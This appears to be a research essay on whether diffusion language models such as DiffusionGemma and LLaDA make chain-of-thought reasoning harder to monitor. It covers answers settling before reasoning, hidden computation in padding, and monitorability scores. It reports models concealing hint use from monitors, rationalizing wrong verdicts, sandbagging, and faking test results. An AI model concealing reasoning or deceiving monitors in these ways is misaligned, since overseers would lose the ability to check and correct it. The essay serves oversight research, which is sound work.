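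This helps legibility, because a developer who wants better answers has a reason to make the model write in reading order. The incentive is weaker where speed matters, because a 16-position window would limit how many positions LLaDA could fill at once. That limit had no effect in these experiments, where LLaDA filled one position per step. Writing in reading order also stopped improving LLaDA 8B's answers on the largest canvas, and it never improved answers on coding tasks.

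### When the reasoning matters to the answer

The order in which tokens settle doesn't prove that the model used the earlier ones. The researchers who repeated the ablation on DiffusionGemma's vectors tested whether it did by replacing some positions in a chain of thought with random tokens, which they held fixed at every step so that the model couldn't repair them. They then counted how often the answer changed, compared with runs in which they held the model's own reasoning fixed.

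The problems included trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting, hard arithmetic, and multi-step problems in which each step uses the previous result. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty. On harder problems, the answer tended to settle later, and scrambling the reasoning tended to change it more often. When scrambling made little difference, the model had become certain of the answer before the reasoning, but when it mattered, the answer had stayed uncertain until the reasoning settled.

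If the answer stays the same after the scrambling, that is fairly strong evidence that the model didn't need the text. A changed answer is weaker evidence that it did, because the random words themselves might confuse the model. The researchers didn't report the same test on Gemma 4, so the results can't show whether diffusion made this kind of rationalization more common.

The pattern probably arises because the sampler keeps the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model can often compute an easy answer in one forward pass, so the sampler can keep that answer before any reasoning is on the canvas. A hard answer depends on intermediate results, and the model doesn't assign it a high probability until those results are written down.

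Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA filled in harder answers later. With 256 steps, answers to simple sums such as X + Y + Z appeared at about step 10, while answers to (X − Y × Z) × W appeared at about step 203. When they made the same model fill positions strictly from left to right, with the answer first, the hardest answers appeared at about step 13. So the delay came from the rule that favors tokens predicted with high confidence.

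That rule depends on the model's confidence, which may not match the problem's difficulty. A model that is confidently wrong will settle its answer early and may then write a tidy argument for it. Settling the answer later isn't enough to make it correct, since LLaDA got only one of the 109 hardest problems right.

### How closely DiffusionGemma follows reading order

If a model mostly settles text from left to right, the finished page is a rough guide to what came first. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded the denoising step at which DiffusionGemma first accepted each token, across 600 replies. They compared this order with reading order using a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

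τ = (C − D) / √(P × U).

C is the number of pairs of tokens in which the model accepted the left one first, D is the number in which it accepted the right one first, P is the number of all pairs, and U is the number of pairs whose tokens it accepted in different steps. A score near 1 means the model worked from left to right, 0 means a token's position was unrelated to when it was accepted, and −1 means the model worked from right to left. In the earlier sentence about pens, the model accepted "pens" and the full stop first and "Four" among the last. For that sentence, C = 6, D = 18, P = 28 and U = 24, so the score is about −0.46.

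| Type of text | Score | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

The math figures imply that the model accepted the left token first in about 58% of pairs, the right one first in about 14%, and both together in the rest. So reading order is a fair guide to which paragraph of a solution the model wrote first, but not to the order in which it wrote the words within a sentence.

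In JSON, a format that AI agents often use to issue commands, the order of the finished text doesn't show the order in which DiffusionGemma settled it. If a command has a field for the reason followed by a field for the action, a reader shouldn't assume that the model settled the reason first. An autoregressive model would at least have written the reason first, even if its earlier computation had already determined the action.

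The record is less tidy than the scores suggest, because the model can undo its choice of a token. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 such reversals, and only 220 of the 600 replies had none. The scores were similar in those 220. DiffusionGemma refills the reversed positions with random tokens, although the paper describes them as returning to blanks.

Asaria and colleagues also caution that the order of acceptance doesn't reveal how the model reasons internally. The researchers who ran the scrambling test found that the order partly follows the logic of the task. When a task required backward reasoning, DiffusionGemma settled the text in a more backward order, though it still tended to go left to right.

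### Computation in the padding

Both the order of the tokens and the discarded drafts appear in the saved canvases. Work that a model does at empty positions doesn't.

Most replies are shorter than the canvas, so the model pads the leftover positions with end-of-sequence tokens, which only mark that the text is over. Its predictions for these positions can settle very early. When Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted with near certainty after a single step that everything past position 55 would be padding. The finished reply had 50 tokens. The network still processed the roughly 200 padding positions at every step.

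In *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, Breckner and Schuster (2026) investigated whether masked diffusion models use padding positions. They gave LLaDA 1.5, Dream and the newer LLaDA 2.0-mini three kinds of problem: sums, small sudokus, and stories in which objects move between boxes. The prompts told the models to answer without reasoning. The models generally did better with a longer canvas, even though the shortest one had enough room for the answer and the extra positions held only padding.

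Because a longer canvas also came with more denoising steps, the researchers then fixed the number of steps and blanks and varied only the padding. Increasing it from 1 to 128 end-of-sequence tokens improved LLaDA 1.5's performance on sudokus by 10% and Dream's by 3%. On the sums and the box stories, four tokens gave most of the benefit.

To test whether padding affects the answer, researchers took pairs of problems that differed in one respect, such as the same sum with plus and minus swapped. They recorded the network's vectors at 16 padding positions while it worked on the first problem, then inserted them at the same positions while it worked on the second. LLaDA 1.5 most often gave the answer to the first problem. Dream's answers to the sums usually matched neither problem, but they matched the first more often than the second.

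This is strong evidence that the padding carries information the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the model calculates in the padding, because the vectors might only hold a copy of the plus or minus sign. The gains from extra padding make some real computation more likely. The researchers also had the models fill in the whole answer in one step during this test, which isn't how the models normally run.

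Diffusion models may "not even show that they think", in Breckner and Schuster's words. An autoregressive model that stops after a short answer has used few positions beyond the prompt, but a diffusion model may have used its whole canvas to produce an equally short answer. The extra positions resemble the filler tokens that help some recent autoregressive models, except that nobody has to add them. This effect arises from training, because LLaDA 1.5 and Dream both learned from examples padded with end-of-sequence tokens that the model could see.

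This loss of coverage affects both users and developers, since a saved canvas shows only a row of end markers. But the loss is limited. In LLaDA and Dream, padding adds hidden parallel computation but no extra sequential steps. In DiffusionGemma, a position that is almost certainly padding has a self-conditioning vector very close to the padding token's embedding, so the vector can carry little other information.

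Developers can probably reduce the effect. LLaDA 2.0-mini was trained to favor filling blocks in order, without using later ones. It barely benefited from added padding and gained more from a written chain of thought.

### Autoregressive models rationalize too

An autoregressive model's answer can also be fixed before the model writes the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. The finished text doesn't show whether this happened, and neither does the order in which the tokens were generated, because the answer comes last either way.

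In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B have an answer before their reasoning text reveals it. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe trained on the model's activations, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by asking a second model to judge from the text so far. When the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal.

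On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the model reading the text could identify the answer only later. On GPQA's harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast accuracy rose for the probe and for the model reading the text. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS had differences of 0.435 and 0.227, so it showed some mismatch even on the hard questions.

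This is much the same pattern as in DiffusionGemma, where easy answers settle before the reasoning and hard ones after it. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also tended to reach the answer earlier, so a stronger autoregressive model may rationalize more on the same questions. It would therefore be wrong to attribute every early answer to diffusion.

An autoregressive model can't erase what it has written, so if it revises its answer during a chain of thought, the revision stays in the text. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift, which makes those passages useful to a reader. DiffusionGemma, by contrast, can overwrite a 9 with an 8 and leave no trace of the mistake or the correction.

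An autoregressive model writes all of its reasoning before the answer, so every word of it could in principle change the answer. A basic masked diffusion model can fill in some of the reasoning after the answer. Those words can't affect the answer, and a user reading the finished text can't tell which ones they are.

### What saved denoising steps can add

If a developer saves the canvases, it is easier to tell whether a diffusion model chose its answer before working out its explanation. Detecting this in an autoregressive model takes a trained probe or repeated interruptions, but the saved canvases provide some of the same information by showing when each token settled. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may make post-hoc reasoning easier to study. If a model settles on an answer in one step and spends many more steps building a convincing explanation, it probably used a simpler method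 than the one it describes.

Saving the record takes little storage. A token from DiffusionGemma's vocabulary takes 18 bits to store, so 16 full canvases of 256 tokens take about 9 kilobytes. Adding the eight most likely candidates at each position, with their probabilities at 16 bits each, brings the total to about 150 kilobytes.

The record may also help identify weak answers. Asaria and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's answers on GSM8K were all correct when it was most certain of the tokens it accepted, compared with 62% when it was least certain. They found no such relationship for factual questions. Autoregressive models also produce probabilities that a developer could save, so this benefit isn't unique to diffusion.

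A log still gives no order for the 25 or so tokens that DiffusionGemma accepts in a single step of a math solution, and it doesn't record what the network did at padding positions. To find out whether the model used a particular token, a developer has to intervene, for instance by scrambling part of the canvas and running the remaining steps again. Engels and colleagues would like to automate the whole analysis, so that a program could report that the model wrote a 3, used it and then replaced it with "Gold".

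All of this requires someone to save and read the intermediate states. Asaria and colleagues had to add code to DiffusionGemma's sampler to record what it accepted. Anyone can do that with an openly available model, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the company to save and share the record. Reading the record also costs more than storing it, and a company that chose diffusion for its speed might not want to pay for that on every reply. It could save everything and examine only the replies that matter most, such as those in which an agent takes an action that is hard to undo.

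## Do monitors catch less when the model is a diffusion model?

Discarded drafts and early answers are a problem for monitoring only if they hide something the monitor needs. The one direct test on a diffusion model is fairly reassuring. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4 on the same tests. However, they could use only half of the datasets, and none of the ones they used tested for misconduct such as lying about a task.

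### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the tests. In each test, a second model, the monitor, reads what the tested model wrote and tries to infer something about that model's behavior.

- Intervention tests change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model. For example, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice science question, and the monitor has to decide whether the model relied on it.
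- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions. If a math problem requires a certain theorem and the model solves it, the monitor should be able to find the theorem in the reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks in which the output reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this.

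### How the score works

A monitor could catch every case by flagging every response, so the score also has to penalize false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the simplest form of the score, sensitivity × specificity, which is the square of their geometric mean. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. In process tests, every correct solution counts as a real case, so there are no false alarms to measure, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports only sensitivity.

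Intervention tests need a correction, because the model might have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* gives the formula:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = min(1, s / R) × √(t₁ × t₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of responses that give the hinted answer with and without the hint. R is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint could have caused. The monitor flags a share s of the hinted answers when the hint is present. Its specificity is t₁ on the other responses with the hint and t₀ on all responses without it.

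Suppose a model answers a question 30 times with a hint pointing to B and 30 times without one.

- It chooses B 20 times with the hint and 5 times without, so R = 15/20 = 0.75.
- The monitor flags 12 of the 20, so s = 0.6 and s / R = 0.8.
- It wrongly flags 1 of the 10 other responses with the hint and 3 of the 30 without, so t₁ and t₀ are both 0.9.

The score is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.72.

This calculation is generous to the monitor because it assumes that all 12 flags fell on the 15 answers that the hint caused. But five of the flags could have fallen on answers that the model would have given anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 7 of the 15, or 47%, and the score would be 0.42. *Learning to Be Monitored* proves that the true detection rate lies between this strict figure and the generous one. In one of its experiments, training raised a model's score by 12.45 points on the generous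 measure and lowered it by 6.22 on the strict one. Two models with the same generous score could therefore differ quite a lot in how often a monitor actually catches them.

The score means little when a hint barely changes the model's answers. If the hint raised the number of B answers from 5 to 6, R would be 1/6, and the monitor would get the maximum sensitivity score by flagging one of the six. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 18 of the 30 responses in each condition to check that the effect is too large to be noise, and calculates the score from the other 12. In this example, the hint would have to raise the share of B answers by about 30 percentage points to pass this check. The paper doesn't report a score for a dataset if fewer than 10% of its questions show an effect.

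Without this filter, a test of whether one of OpenAI's models deliberately gave wrong answers made the model appear less monitorable as training went on. The model had mostly stopped giving such answers, so the score was measuring noise.

### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues started with the 12 datasets in OpenAI's public release and could compare the models on six of them.

| Type | Dataset | What the monitor looks for | Usable |
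|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | DAFT, science and math | Use of a hint | Yes |
| Intervention | GPQA, graduate-level science | Use of a hint | Yes |
| Intervention | GPQA Encoded | Use of a hint written in a cipher | Yes |
| Intervention | Scruples, user blames the author of a story | Deference to the user's opinion | Yes |
| Intervention | Scruples, user defends the author | Deference to the user's opinion | No |
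| Intervention | Scruples, user is the author | Deference to the user | No |
| Intervention | AIME, competition math | Use of a hint | No |
| Intervention | Memory Advice | Influence of the user's demographic details | No |
| Intervention | WMDP Sandbagging | Deliberately wrong answers under threat of deletion | No |
| Process | AIME, competition math | The theorem a solution needs | Yes |
| Process | GPQA, physics | The theorem a solution needs | Yes |
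| Outcome-property | Flaky Tools | Lying about reading a chart that was missing | No |

The comparison excludes five intervention datasets because at least one of the models didn't respond strongly enough to the change in the prompt. It excludes Flaky Tools because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, which leaves no evidence about whether a monitor would have caught the model if it had lied. The excluded datasets were the only ones about demographic bias, deliberate underperformance and lying.

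Engels and colleagues plot the scores with 95% error bars, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data. "Similarly monitorable" means that they saw no clear difference, so they could have missed a small loss. For example, if a monitor caught 80 out of 100 cases from each of two models, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points.

The Scruples dataset may not have been very informative. OpenAI found that its own models had very low monitorability on Scruples. If the same is true of Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma had little room to do worse.

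The monitor read each model's final answer as well as its chain of thought. On the hint tests, a monitor that had the hint could score almost perfectly by flagging every response that gave the hinted answer, without reading the reasoning. Monitors probably don't rely on this shortcut much, since OpenAI found that they did far worse with only actions and final outputs. Still, hiding the answer from the monitor, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* does, would test more directly whether diffusion removes information from the reasoning.

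### The effect of shorter reasoning

DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every evaluation. OpenAI found that models tend to be more monitorable when they think for longer, so the shorter chains should have lowered DiffusionGemma's score. The two models still scored about the same, which is mildly encouraging.

Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for length because developers can't set how long either model thinks. Other comparisons can avoid this problem. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same tests to Beam and compares it with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because that model has several settings for reasoning effort.

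But correcting for length could also hide part of the effect of diffusion. If DiffusionGemma writes less because it works out more on the canvas, the missing text is part of the loss of legibility that people are worried about. A fair comparison would report scores both at each model's usual length and at equal lengths.

### When a model tries to hide its reasoning

Engels and colleagues tested the models' default behavior, without asking them to hide anything. Research on looped models, which run their layers several times for each token, suggests that such tests could miss a problem. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested models from ByteDance's Ouro family with different numbers of loops. The prompts contained a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and the monitor had to determine whether the model had used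 it.

When they told the model with 1.4 billion parameters to conceal the cue, going from four loops to eight lowered its monitorability on three kinds of question:

| Questions | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline, and looped models as a group were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Extra hidden computation can therefore barely reduce monitorability in a general comparison and still help a model conceal something on particular tasks. These results may not apply to DiffusionGemma, because the models tested were small and its hidden computation works differently, but researchers could easily give DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 the same instruction to conceal a hint.

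Wang and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the cue worked at every number of loops, so each score came from the same set. Engels and colleagues say they excluded whole datasets but don't mention matching individual questions. If their filter kept different questions for each model, the similarity between the models' scores could be partly a coincidence.

### What a single canvas might hide

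The most important limitation is that the responses spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma generates in order from left to right, like an ordinary model. Engels and colleagues say this may partly explain their result, and that monitorability within a single canvas could in principle be much lower.

Suppose a model writes "the professor suggests B" and then builds an argument for B that looks independent. An autoregressive model can't remove the first sentence. DiffusionGemma can replace it, as it replaced the digit 3 with "Gold", but only until it moves on to the next canvas. It can therefore revise any part of a reply that fits on one canvas until the end, but in a long response, most of the reasoning is on finished canvases by the time the model gives its answer.

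Engels and colleagues propose new tests in which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens. The questions would need to be too hard for either model to answer without reasoning, since both might otherwise use a hint silently. Gemma 4 would need to answer in a similar number of tokens. Researchers could then run the monitor once on the finished text alone and once with the saved canvases added. If the monitor caught less in DiffusionGemma's finished text than in Gemma 4's, but did as well once it had the canvases, diffusion would have made the reasoning harder to monitor for users but not for developers. The result would matter more if developers made canvases larger, because complex reasoning could then fit on a single canvas.

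### Evidence from other diffusion models

No comparable test seems to exist for LLaDA, Dream or Mercury, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs. The closest is in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026), which tested LLaDA 8B on fact-checking. The model was given 500 claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and a justification, all within 64 tokens. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

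Devasier then locked a wrong verdict in place on the canvas and had LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the verdict, which would alert a monitor. In the other 56% it supported the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic or invented facts. A monitor that read only those justifications could easily take them for the real reasons. But the study didn't test a monitor or repeat the experiment on an autoregressive model, which might justify a wrong verdict just as often if someone wrote the verdict for it.

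Making LLaDA write most of the justification before its verdict didn't help either. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification led the model to abandon correct verdicts. A developer who put the reasoning first to aid monitoring would have lost accuracy on this task, although working in reading order improved LLaDA's math in the experiments by Yeom and colleagues.

DiffusionGemma's result may not carry over to these models, because it was converted from Gemma 4 and still tends to write from left to right. Findings on LLaDA and Dream also conflict. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) describes LLaDA as filling in text almost entirely from left to right and Dream as more flexible, but Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA often fixed its answer before its reasoning, while Dream rarely did. Differences in settings and tasks probably explain the conflict. A monitorability score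 may therefore apply only to the model and settings tested.

### What it costs to read the drafts

If the finished text were less informative, a developer could also give the monitor the intermediate states, but monitoring would then take much more compute. With 16 denoising steps per canvas, a monitor that read the top guess for every position at each step would process 16 times as much text as the finished chain of thought, or 128 times as much if it read the top eight guesses.

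Engels and colleagues suggest filtering out duplicates and tokens that resemble the finished text. If this removed 85% of the top guesses, in line with their study of real conversations, the rest would be a little over twice as long as the chain of thought. But the filter might remove useful evidence, such as a "sixteen" that the model later changed to "forty-eight". Engels and colleagues think the extra information in intermediate tokens might make diffusion models more monitorable than similar autoregressive ones, but they haven't yet tested whether it helps a monitor.

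Probes need much less compute, because they don't require a second language model. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts in four diffusion models. On most of the models, using the vectors from every denoising step worked better than using only those from the last step. Their full system runs a simple probe on every prompt, and runs a larger one when the simple probe is close to undecided at many steps. It has at most 0.93 million parameters, about 0.01% as many as an 8-billion-parameter model.

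Liu and colleagues classified prompts, which is easier than finding a hidden step in a model's reasoning. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Even so, access to a model's internals can make up for some missing text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and latent reasoning on math and question answering in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* How well monitors detected a model's reliance on a hint depended more on the task and their access to its internals than on whether it wrote its reasoning down.

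Questioning the model afterward also takes little compute. OpenAI found that follow-ups such as "Did you do something sketchy?" made its models more monitorable, mainly because their new chains of thought revealed more than their answers did. This might work less well for a diffusion model. DiffusionGemma keeps only the final text once it finishes a canvas, so it would have no record of a draft it had overwritten.

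## How far do diffusion models trail the frontier?

How much harm a loss of legibility can do depends on how capable the model is and what it is used for. A model too weak to plan a deception can't hide one on its canvas, and a model that does only minor work has little opportunity to cause damage. Diffusion models are well behind the best autoregressive ones, so someone could accept all the evidence about vanished drafts and early answers and still regard diffusion as a minor problem.

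This argument works best for elaborate misconduct. Korbak and colleagues expect the worst behavior to require hard reasoning, which a weak model can't do in any form. The argument is less convincing for a coding assistant that fakes a test result, since that takes little planning. It also holds only as long as the gap lasts, so the cause of the gap matters as much as its size. The gap will probably persist if diffusion itself makes models much weaker, but it could close quickly if it exists because developers have so far applied diffusion only to small models.

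### From Gemini Diffusion to Mercury 3

Most of the larger diffusion models have scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The first row below comes from Google and the others from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

| Released | Model | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini Diffusion | 40.4% | 30.9% |
| February 2026 | Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | 75.2% | 79.4% |
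| 2026 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100 billion parameters | 68.7% | 39.4% |
| 2026 | Nemotron Diffusion, 14 billion parameters | 47.0% | 28.6% |
| June 2026 | DiffusionGemma | 73.2% | 69.1% |

Gemini Diffusion roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, at coding. It scored well below Flash-Lite's 56.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions. Nine months later, Mercury 2 scored almost twice as high as Gemini Diffusion on the same test.

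The open models other than DiffusionGemma are weaker, though some of their scores look unreliable. LLaDA 2.1 Flash scored 80% on AIME 2026, a set of hard competition problems, but only 45% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. A model that can solve the competition problems should be able to solve the grade-school ones, so the test settings may partly explain the gap. The instruction-following version of iLLaDA, from June 2026, trails Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an autoregressive model from 2024.

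Inception has released two more models since August 2026, Mercury 2.5 on September 8 and Mercury 3 on October 19. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* described that model as comparable to budget models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and, as far as the company knew, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the current small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while running four to eight times faster.

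Mercury 3 may well be the strongest diffusion model available, but the evidence for this comes from Inception and its customers. The day after the release, Constantin (2026) noted in *Inception's Mercury 3* that no outside group had published a test of the model. Inception's comparisons also depend on how it configures rival models. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason, and in September Inception compared Mercury 2.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna set to low effort.

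One customer's result suggests that Mercury 3 can compete with larger models on some practical tasks. TinyFish, which builds web agents, tested it on 50 navigation tasks on live websites. Mercury 3 completed half of them, considerably more than OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error on Mercury 3's score is about 14 percentage points. Inception's announcement also doesn't give GPT-6.1 Sol's score or effort setting.

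### Compared with the strongest models

The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on AI models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Its *Mercury 2.5* gives that model a score of 12, just below the median of 13 for models in its price range. At about the same time, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with 53, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. The scores come from slightly different releases of version 4.3 of the index, but that can't explain a 41-point difference.

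Mercury 3 probably narrows this gap, but it's hard to know by how much. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a harder set of tests in late October. On these tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 at its highest effort setting, and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. If Mercury 3 does match Haiku at that setting, it would be 22 points behind Opus but ahead of every openly available model that Artificial Analysis tested, the best of which scored 32.

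That would be a remarkable jump for a company whose previous model was below the median for its price range six weeks earlier. One possible explanation is that the comparison was made at lower effort. Effort settings make a large difference on this index, where Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest.

Meanwhile, frontier models have kept improving. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher still. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, suggests that diffusion models could match traditional frontier models within a year. Even on Inception's account of its own model, they would have to gain at least 26 points while the leading models continue to improve.

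Index points don't convert easily into months, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing old tests with harder ones. GPQA Diamond has changed less and gives a rough estimate:

- DiffusionGemma scored 73.2% in June 2026. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 73.3% in September 2024, about 21 months earlier.
- Mercury 2 scored 75.2% in February 2026. OpenAI's full o1 model, released in December 2024, had already passed that score, about 14 months earlier.

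These estimates probably understate how far diffusion models trail the frontier. GPQA consists of self-contained questions, which small models have become much better at answering. The Intelligence Index puts more weight on long tasks that require using tools and correcting mistakes, and Mercury 2.5 scored less than a quarter of what the leaders did on the index. The ability to carry out long tasks is also more relevant than question answering to whether a model could pursue a hidden plan.

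### What the conversion cost Gemma 4

Comparing diffusion models with the frontier mixes the effects of diffusion and model size. DiffusionGemma activates only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, so it would trail the strongest models even if it generated one token at a time. Comparing it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has almost the same network, gives a better idea of how much diffusion lowers performance.

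DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, so its drop in scores from Gemma 4 can be divided into two parts. The additional training accounts for the difference between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma in autoregressive mode, and switching the same model to diffusion accounts for the rest. The scores below are from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, with every model reasoning before it answers. The averages are this report's calculation.

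| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition math) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer-service agent) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
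| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | 82.1 | 78.2 | 73.8 |

The average leaves out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because DiffusionGemma often failed to mark the end of its reasoning there and lost points even when its work was correct. It also leaves out Codeforces, which uses a different scale.

DiffusionGemma scores an average of 8.3 points lower than Gemma 4, with 3.9 points lost to the additional training and 4.3 to generating text by diffusion (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The loss is tiny on easy problems and large on hard ones. On AIME, DiffusionGemma scores 15 points lower when it generates by diffusion than when it generates autoregressively. On the three tests of customer-service agents, it trails Gemma 4 by an average of 12 points, but about two-thirds of that gap remains when it generates autoregressively.

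This pattern gives some support to the argument from weakness. To deceive its overseers, a model would need to reason through hard problems and act over many steps, and DiffusionGemma has lost more of those abilities than of its general knowledge.

Part of the loss comes from training that shortened the model's answers, not from diffusion. On the seven benchmarks with complete data, Gemma 4 writes an average of 7,207 tokens per answer, while DiffusionGemma writes 5,184 in autoregressive mode and 4,001 with diffusion. Its last training stage cut its answers to almost half their previous length, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* acknowledges that this deprives it of the improvement that longer reasoning usually brings. Some of the text may therefore be missing from its chains of thought because Google DeepMind trained it for speed, and a developer with other priorities could probably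 restore it.

Judging by GPQA scores, the conversion to diffusion accounts for at most six months of the 21-month lag, and the other 15 or so come from starting with a small model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Gemma 4's score of 82.3% by March 2025, six months after o1-preview matched DiffusionGemma's.

### Converting a stronger model

A laboratory that wanted a much better diffusion model could start from a much better autoregressive one. Google DeepMind started from the finished version of Gemma 4 and needed less than 10% as many tokens as its original training, in two stages:

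1. The model learned to restore corrupted canvases. It could answer simple questions after a moderate amount of this training, but needed much more before it could sustain a long chain of thought.
2. The model then generated its own answers, and training rewarded good ones while teaching it to reach them in fewer denoising steps. This added 10 points to its average on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and raised its output from 5 tokens per forward pass to nearly 20.

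A better conversion might lose less performance. During the first stage, scores kept rising by a similar amount with each doubling of training, but the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* says the team kept that stage fairly short because of its compute budget. The report also attributes the gap to the emphasis on speed and to design choices inherited from Gemma 4 that may not suit diffusion.

The main reason to convert a model is speed. When a chip serves one user, it spends most of its time moving the model's parameters out of memory and has computing power to spare. Processing 256 positions together therefore takes DiffusionGemma only about three times as long as Gemma 4 takes to process one. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, one denoising step takes 13.56 milliseconds and yields an average of 19.74 finished tokens:

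19.74 tokens ÷ 0.01356 seconds ≈ 1,456 tokens per second.

Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. DiffusionGemma also generates fewer tokens per answer. At the average lengths and speeds in the technical report, it would take about 3 seconds to write an answer, compared with about 24 seconds for Gemma 4.

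DiffusionGemma's speed advantage shrinks when many people use the same chip. At about 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma, because the chip no longer has spare computing power. Large AI companies normally serve many users at once, so diffusion might raise their costs even if it made each answer faster. But the team hadn't yet optimized DiffusionGemma for many simultaneous requests, and the improvements they suggest could change the point at which Gemma 4 overtakes it.

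A company also has little reason to make its flagship model worse by switching it to diffusion. The top models on the Intelligence Index are only a few points apart, so a drop like DiffusionGemma's could put a leading company behind its competitors. A company would more plausibly start with a cheaper, faster product. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 22 points below Claude Opus 5.5, so a diffusion version of Opus could lose 10 points and still be much stronger than Haiku. That model would also be much more capable than any diffusion model whose legibility researchers have tested.

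It's uncertain whether the conversion would work as well on a model that large. DiffusionGemma is a single example, and the loss could grow or shrink with size. But the results do show that a laboratory wouldn't necessarily need a year or two to close a gap of a year or two between the best diffusion model and the frontier.

### Does diffusion scale?

Training a diffusion model from scratch is less attractive. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) found that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive training to predict text equally well. Both methods improved at a similar rate as compute increased, so the disadvantage stayed roughly constant. Far fewer companies could afford to multiply the cost of training a frontier model by 16 than to add a tenth to it.

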